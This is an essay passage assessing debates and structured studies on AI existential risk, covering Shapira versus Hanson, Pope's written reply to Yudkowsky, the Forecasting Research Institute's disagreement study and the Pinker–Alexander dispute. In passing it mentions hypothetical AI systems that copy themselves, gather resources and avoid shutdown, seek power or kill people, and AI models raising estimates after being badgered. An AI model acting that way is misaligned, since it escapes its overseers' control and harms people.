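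Despite these faults, a vote like this records what people believed before they heard the arguments, which comments rarely do. Few listeners write comments, and on a show with a regular following, most of those who do will share the host's opinions. Suppose 1,000 people listen to a debate between Shapira and Hanson, and 800 of them agree with Shapira at the start. Hanson wins over 100 of the 800 and loses nobody, and 2% of each side then leaves a comment. Shapira's side would leave 14 comments and the rest would leave 6, even though Hanson was the only one who changed anyone's mind.

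| | Before | After | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree with Shapira | 800 | 700 | 14 |
| Agree with Hanson | 200 | 300 | 6 |

In this example, Hanson wins by ten points under the Munk rules, a bigger swing than the one in Toronto. But anyone reading the comments would find more than twice as many people on Shapira's side and conclude that Hanson had lost. The comments would look the same if the 700 people on Shapira's side and the 300 on Hanson's had held those opinions all along. The real audience figures are unknown.

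In June 2026, Shapira defended his case for doom against a series of challengers at LessOnline, a conference in Berkeley. The audience's votes decided when each challenger should make way for the next (Shapira, 2026).

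## Did the formats allow real engagement?

Two people can understand each other perfectly and still disagree, so persistent disagreement doesn't prove that a conversation failed. Four questions that don't depend on who was right give a fairer test. Did each side restate the other's view in terms the other accepted? Did the objections address premises the other side held? Did each side say what would change its mind? Did anybody later revise a view? A failure to revise counts least, since someone who was right has nothing to revise.

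| Test | Bankless, April 2023 | Doom Debates, July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Each restates the other's view acceptably | No, Yudkowsky wasn't there | Both tried, with partial success |
| Objections meet actual premises | Partly | Often, but some only in Shapira's later commentary |
| Each says what would change his mind | No sign of it | Hanson did, Shapira only afterwards |
| Someone later revises a view | No known change by Hanson or Yudkowsky | No known change by either man as a result |

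### An argument with one side missing

The Bankless episode had little chance of allowing real engagement because Yudkowsky was absent, Hanson hadn't been through the episode he was there to rebut, and the hosts were new to AI. One host sensibly began by asking Hanson what he thought Yudkowsky's assumptions were. Hanson honestly qualified his description of the scenario with "as I understand it", but nobody in the conversation could tell him where Yudkowsky would object.

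In the introduction, Hoffman praised Hanson for reasoning, like Yudkowsky, in a linear, logical way that was easy to follow. He later told Hanson on Bankless that Yudkowsky had led the hosts down a simple and logical path to "the brink". So Hoffman had followed two clear arguments to opposite conclusions. Somebody needed to find the step where the arguments diverge, which is very hard for a beginner who hears them two months apart.

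Time was also short. Bankless's topic list for the episode has one segment for Yudkowsky's counterpoint, lasting four and a half minutes. The conversation moves from AI to aliens and crypto after about 71 minutes, with almost a third of the episode left.

Hanania had the same problem, though he did ask Yudkowsky to come on and got no reply. In *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence as a "Magical Potion"*, Hanania admits that he may seem to have set out to disprove the doomers. He explains that he happened to know two of their smartest critics already, Hanson and the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker, and that both were generous with their time. He adds that these conversations shifted his views quite a bit. That is unsurprising, since he could try out a thought on either sceptic but had to imagine what a doomer would say back.

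### Twenty topics and a rehearsal

Shapira prepared far more. In *Rationalist Podcasts Unite!*, an episode he recorded with the hosts of another show, Shapira (2025) said that Hanson was probably among the three guests he had prepared for most intensively. Yudkowsky had "tapped out" of debating Hanson, so Shapira would stand in for him.

Shapira went through his outline on air three days before the debate. The chapter list from Doom Debates has about twenty topics, including timelines, whether intelligence is one thing or many, the feasibility of alignment, and how Hanson's views had changed over the previous decade. The debate ran for a little over two hours, so covering them all would have left about six minutes for each. Shapira admitted afterwards that he didn't always respond to exactly what Hanson was saying, partly because he was steering him towards the outline.

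Shapira had also rehearsed Hanson's side. In Doom Debates' *Robin Hanson debate prep* (2024), a 93-minute episode from 30 June, he argued against doom as "Robin" while a guest, David Xu, defended the doomer position. This exercise is known as an Ideological Turing Test, a name that comes from Bryan Caplan, an economist at Hanson's university. In Caplan's version, you pretend to hold a view while people who hold it try to pick out the impostor. But Xu is a doomer like Shapira, so he was poorly placed to notice errors in the imitation, and Hanson, who could have pointed them out, wasn't involved. Shapira later conceded that the rehearsal hadn't let him fully anticipate Hanson's answers.

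In the debate itself, Hanson most visibly tried to restate his opponent's view. After Shapira described the money-making script that nobody could stop, Hanson asked whether the main worry was that people would get bad advice. Shapira said that was a poor characterisation, because it suggested someone slowly acting on the advice. Hanson then suggested that people would authorise bad projects. Shapira accepted this but said the authorisation was trivial, because the person is basically just pressing enter. Hanson then turned to his argument about rival AIs.

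Live conversation is good at clearing up misunderstandings early. Hanson and Shapira needed only a few turns to get from a misunderstanding to a real disagreement. A writer who also thought Shapira was claiming that bad advice will end the world could have spent three pages refuting that idea.

Hanson and Shapira engaged less well on alignment. Shapira mentioned reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method in which people rate an AI's answers and the AI learns to produce answers they like. He asked whether it bothered Hanson that OpenAI and Anthropic admit this won't be enough for superintelligent systems. Hanson said not especially, since almost any firm whose product some people consider risky will express concern about hypothetical future versions of it. His answer was reasonable, but because Shapira had asked about what the companies admit, neither man discussed whether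 the method would fail.

Shapira explained only in his written commentary that people can't usefully rate work far beyond them, such as an enormous program with a huge manual. He added that Hanson would probably reply that people would add to the rating method or find some process for making each new version adequate. That guess is plausible, but Shapira wrote both the argument and the reply.

Shapira said his commentary was better than the debate because he had more time to think. He estimated that his live arguments were about 60% as good as they would have been if he could have stopped time. A debater has perhaps five seconds to find a flaw in what he has just heard, while also deciding what to say and where to take the conversation next. Afterwards, Shapira spent five hours with the recording and felt he was listening twice as closely as he had during the debate.

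Hanson would presumably also have done better with five hours and the ability to pause. He could have commented under the post, as other readers did, but he had no turn to speak in the analysis episode or to write in the written version. This matters in judging who won, because Shapira has never had to defend some of his best arguments, including the one from instant diffusion, against an opponent.

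### Who has to prove what?

Near the end of the debate, Hanson said it would have helped to see in advance the scenario that most worried Shapira. Hanson could have read it and thought about it, and then they could have examined it in detail. He suggested that Shapira write a short essay. He thought conversations like this generally go better when one person summarises a position as concisely as possible and the other reads it first.

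Shapira answered, again in the commentary, that doomers hold the simple default position. He got this from Yudkowsky, who thinks they can only respond to each sceptic's particular objections or write out a vast branching set of counterarguments. Shapira said that the website AISafety.info is already such a set. The default position is that people are close to building superintelligent AI but aren't close to knowing how to align or control it, which bodes badly for us. Shapira said he would keep thinking about how to present it.

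A website that answers every possible objection doesn't really meet Hanson's request for a few pages about how things go wrong. The preparation was also lopsided, since Shapira could read nearly everything Hanson had written about AI doom, while Hanson had to work out Shapira's position as they talked. Shapira had published a reply to Hanson in 2023, but in it he mostly argued with Hanson's assumptions.

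It is also not obvious that doom is the default. Shapira describes the argument as a "Doom Train", with a stop for each reason people give for not being worried. To stay on until the end, he says, you have to believe that superintelligence is coming fairly soon, that there is a lot of room above human intelligence, that very smart machines won't simply become moral, that they will tend to seek power, and that people won't manage to align them. He says the arguments form a lattice more than a line, and he considers all the reasons for getting off weak. But each of those five beliefs is a claim about the world that needs evidence. A conclusion that requires all five looks rather like Hanson's chain of assumptions, although the assumptions are different.

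Hanson also had a default, which was to expect the usual trends to continue unless he had a believable theory that predicted something else. When Shapira proposed that he watch measures other than job automation, Hanson asked what theory predicted a departure from those trends and whether he should believe it.

The choice of default can largely determine the conclusion. If two people agree that a piece of evidence is twice as likely in a world heading for doom as in a safe one, someone who started with a 1% probability of doom should move to about 2%, and someone who started at 50% should move to about 67%. Even if the evidence is ten times as likely in the doomed world, they end up at about 9% and 91%. They can therefore agree on every observation and still be far apart. When Shapira and Hanson each say the other has to make the case, they are disagreeing about where to start, and neither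 can settle that by claiming the default. Hanson has to explain why machines that may outthink everybody belong with earlier technologies, and Shapira has to explain why they don't.

The burden of proof is different when the question is what to do about AI. Regulators make a drug company show that its product is reasonably safe before selling it, rather than making patients prove that it's dangerous. By that standard, the companies building AI have the most to prove, whatever Hanson and Shapira think of each other's arguments. But halting AI worldwide would also have serious downsides, so anyone proposing it needs a better reason than that nobody has ruled out disaster.

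Shapira later moved some way towards what Hanson had asked for. When he debated challengers at LessOnline in June 2026, he began with three claims: that "godlike" superintelligence is coming soon, that people won't align the first ones, and that the outcome is lethal even if they do. Each challenger then attacked one claim. The claims don't amount to a scenario, but an opponent at least knows what he has to refute.

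### Point by point, in writing

Soon after Yudkowsky's Bankless episode, the alignment researcher Quintin Pope, who put the chance of doom at around 5%, published a long written reply. He cited Hanson's observation that outsiders tend to attack a small group's conclusion without learning its arguments, and set out, as an insider, to address the arguments themselves. He went through the podcast in order, quoting or summarising Yudkowsky's claims and explaining what he thought was wrong with them.

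The result is much more specific than anything Hanson had time for. Hanson told the Bankless hosts that people had tried getting AI systems to improve themselves and that it usually didn't work very well. Pope listed eleven kinds of attempt, including networks that edit their own internal settings and language models that rewrite their own training data. He also concluded that mostly they didn't work very well, but a reader who doubts him can look them up. (The list stops in early 2023, so it's a poor guide to what AI systems can do now.)

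Pope also criticised Yudkowsky's use of ice cream to argue that training a mind for one thing can leave it wanting another. In Yudkowsky's example, evolution favoured people who liked sugar, salt and fat because those foods helped them survive, and people then invented ice cream, which suits those tastes better than anything in nature. Pope argued that evolution gave people brain circuits that reward eating such foods. When somebody eats ice cream, these circuits respond and make that person keener to eat it again, and without that reward the taste for ice cream wouldn't form.

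Pope's lesson for AI is that developers shouldn't reward a system for doing bad things. He added that this isn't easy, because they often train an AI with a reward system that was itself learned, and they don't know exactly what it rewards. Doomers would say that this difficulty is most of the problem. Still, Pope responds to a premise Yudkowsky actually stated, and Pope is open about where his own objection is weakest.

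Writing has its own drawbacks. Pope sometimes had to guess what Yudkowsky meant, when in conversation he could have asked. He was also criticizing remarks that Yudkowsky had made aloud to two beginners. For instance, he objected that Yudkowsky's definition of superintelligence set the bar too high, because an AI could be dangerous while still being worse than people at some tasks. That objection corrects the definition but gives little reason to expect a safer future. Pope also debated Shapira live on Twitter in 2023, in an 80-minute exchange that Shapira reissued in March 2026.

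Hanson and Yudkowsky began their debate in writing in 2008. Although they could take as long as they liked over each reply, neither persuaded the other.

### Eight weeks together

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) tested whether people would agree if they had enough time and made a serious effort to understand each other. The team included Karger and Tetlock, whose earlier tournament had found a large gap between AI experts and superforecasters.

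Researchers recruited 22 people, half of them worried about AI and half sceptical. The worried participants were all specialists in the subject, and most of the sceptics were superforecasters. Over eight weeks in 2023, they read background material, discussed it, and looked for questions whose answers by 2030 would most change their minds. Each participant spent between 25 and 100 hours on this. Even 25 hours is more than ten times the length of Shapira's debate with Hanson.

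The median worried participant's estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% at the start to 20% at the end, while the median sceptic's rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. The ratio between the two estimates fell from 250 to about 170.

The researchers found that each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so poor communication doesn't seem to explain their disagreement. The participants also found some shared cruxes. One of the best was whether an independent evaluator would conclude before 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. But the researchers calculated that learning the answer to one of their top questions would, on average, narrow the twenty-point gap by only about one percentage point.

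The groups were closer on the distant future. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would have severe effects within the next thousand years, such as human extinction, a major fall in population or very low wellbeing, and the worried group gave 40%. The sceptics could therefore imagine AI going badly but, like Hanson, mostly doubted that it would happen soon.

Twenty-two people is a small sample, and the researchers had chosen them because they disagreed, so undecided people might have moved further. But these participants did most of what Bankless and Doom Debates failed to do, and they still disagreed. The researchers thought the remaining gap came largely from differences in worldview, such as how much weight to give the slow pace of past change. If that's right, a longer or better-organised debate between Hanson and Shapira would probably have informed the audience better without bringing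 the two men much closer.

### A duel declined

In September 2026, a public dispute arose over whether live debate is useful. Pinker's posts about AI risk had frustrated Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten. On 20 September, Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate, "anywhere, anytime", saying Pinker should defend his position against someone who would push back.

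Pinker declined six days later. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) called such debates "a spectator sport, not an epistemic tool". He argued that they reduce a complicated issue to two sides, reward clever put-downs, bring out the instinct to dominate, and depend on who happens to be in the audience. He said he had taken part in only one, where an opponent opened by calling his hair effeminate. Pinker's side won that debate. Alexander had wanted an audience vote with money bet on the result, and Pinker replied that people should bet on predictions they can check, not on persuading a crowd.

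In his written reply, Alexander agreed that debating in person is confrontational and bad for finding the truth, but said that wasn't why he had proposed it. He thought Pinker's public comments had been dishonourable, and joked that he had suggested a debate only because California law forbids challenging people to duels. He wanted to read Pinker's words back to him on a stage and ask "Really? Really?" after each sentence.

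An essayist can skip an awkward question more easily than a debater can in front of a live audience, and this is a stronger argument for live debate than it may seem. Pinker mostly questions whether debates help people find the truth, which doesn't make them a bad way to hold people to what they have said. An audience vote wouldn't hold a debater to his words, but a host who asks direct questions can. Shapira, for example, asked Hanson what would make him worry about rapid extinction, and Hanson answered.

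Alexander then did in writing much of what he had wanted to do on stage. He compared Pinker's comments on language models from 2019, 2022 and 2023 with what later models could do. In 2022, both had taken part in an argument about whether bigger models would overcome failures such as being unable to add one trophy to two others. Alexander said they would, and GPT-4 solved the trophy problem. In a live debate, it would be hard for a speaker to gather four years of quotations, or for an opponent to answer them fairly without looking them up.

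Pinker replied in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), published on 23 November. He headed its first part "Really? Really?" and turned that question on *AI 2027*, a forecast Alexander had co-written in which an AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. Quillette lists the reading time as 52 minutes, compared with eight for the open letter. So each man was now working through the other's text, which is more than Hanson and Yudkowsky have done in public since ChatGPT appeared.

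The essays contained some showmanship. Alexander promised to move on from Pinker's arguments to "directly impugning your honor", and Pinker began with a comic song about nuclear war. But the Chinese technology site IT之家, summarising coverage of the open letter, reported that Pinker had also admitted underestimating how capable language models would become and failing to foresee how recklessly companies would release them. He made these admissions in a letter explaining why he wouldn't debate.

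Other people wanted a public debate anyway. Alexander says that many podcasters and debating societies offered to host one before Pinker had answered. Shapira discussed the dispute with the author Robert Wright in *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright*, and called one segment "Does Pinker Owe Us a Debate?"

### Guests who changed their minds

Shapira told his fellow podcasters in 2025 that his guests usually don't change their views at all. His "greatest victory" was a guest whose P(doom) had gone up by five percentage points. He still thought the episodes were useful as a catalogue of the many positions people hold. His own P(doom) was still 50%, which he now defined as the chance of civilisation ending by 2040.

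He partly blamed the guests. He wished more of them would state the belief that mattered most to their conclusion and let him attack it, but many dodged or defended their egos. He was equally candid about himself, comparing his role to "camping", a tactic in shooting games in which a player stays in one spot and picks off whoever comes past. He said he tries to keep an open mind, but that the world needs somebody to sit there and repeat the warning.

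Shapira used to dismiss unemployment as a minor concern, until David Duvenaud came on the show and persuaded him to take gradual disempowerment seriously. The change made him more worried, so it was easier for him than conceding to Hanson would have been.

Eneasz Brodski, one of the other hosts, thought it was unrealistic to expect someone to change their mind within a single conversation. He had once defended belief in God in internet arguments, and he gave it up only after months of returning to the subject. If he is typical, asking guests for a new number at the end of an episode will miss most of the changes that debates help to cause. It will also be very hard to tell, months later, which conversation changed a guest's mind.

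Noah Smith, the economics blogger, is the most prominent exception. On his first Doom Debates appearance, in December 2025, he put the chance of human extinction from AI at 0.1%. By March 2026 he had returned and said his P(doom) was roughly 10%. In *This Top Economist's P(Doom) Just Shot Up 10x!*, Shapira congratulated him and called the change breaking news because prominent people so rarely move that far.

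The 0.1% figure covered only extinction, while the 10% also includes the collapse of civilisation, which Smith thought he would previously have put at about 1%. The title's factor of ten comes from comparing that 1% with the 10%. He now worries about what he calls a genie, an extremely capable AI with no stable aims of its own, which somebody could use to design a virus far deadlier than COVID. Such an AI might arrive well before a godlike one.

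Smith gave several reasons for the change, and Shapira's arguments weren't prominent among them. He had seen what AI agents could do, and he had read forecasters whose estimates clustered around zero and 10%. He had also talked to the economist Chad Jones, who had come to think that the worst possibilities would arrive before the best ones. Less convincingly, he had questioned several AI models and, by his own account, "badgered" them until their estimates rose from 1.5% to 10%. The December debate may have got him thinking about the subject again, but his estimate for the danger that Yudkowsky and Shapira emphasise, a superintelligence that decides to kill everyone, had hardly moved.
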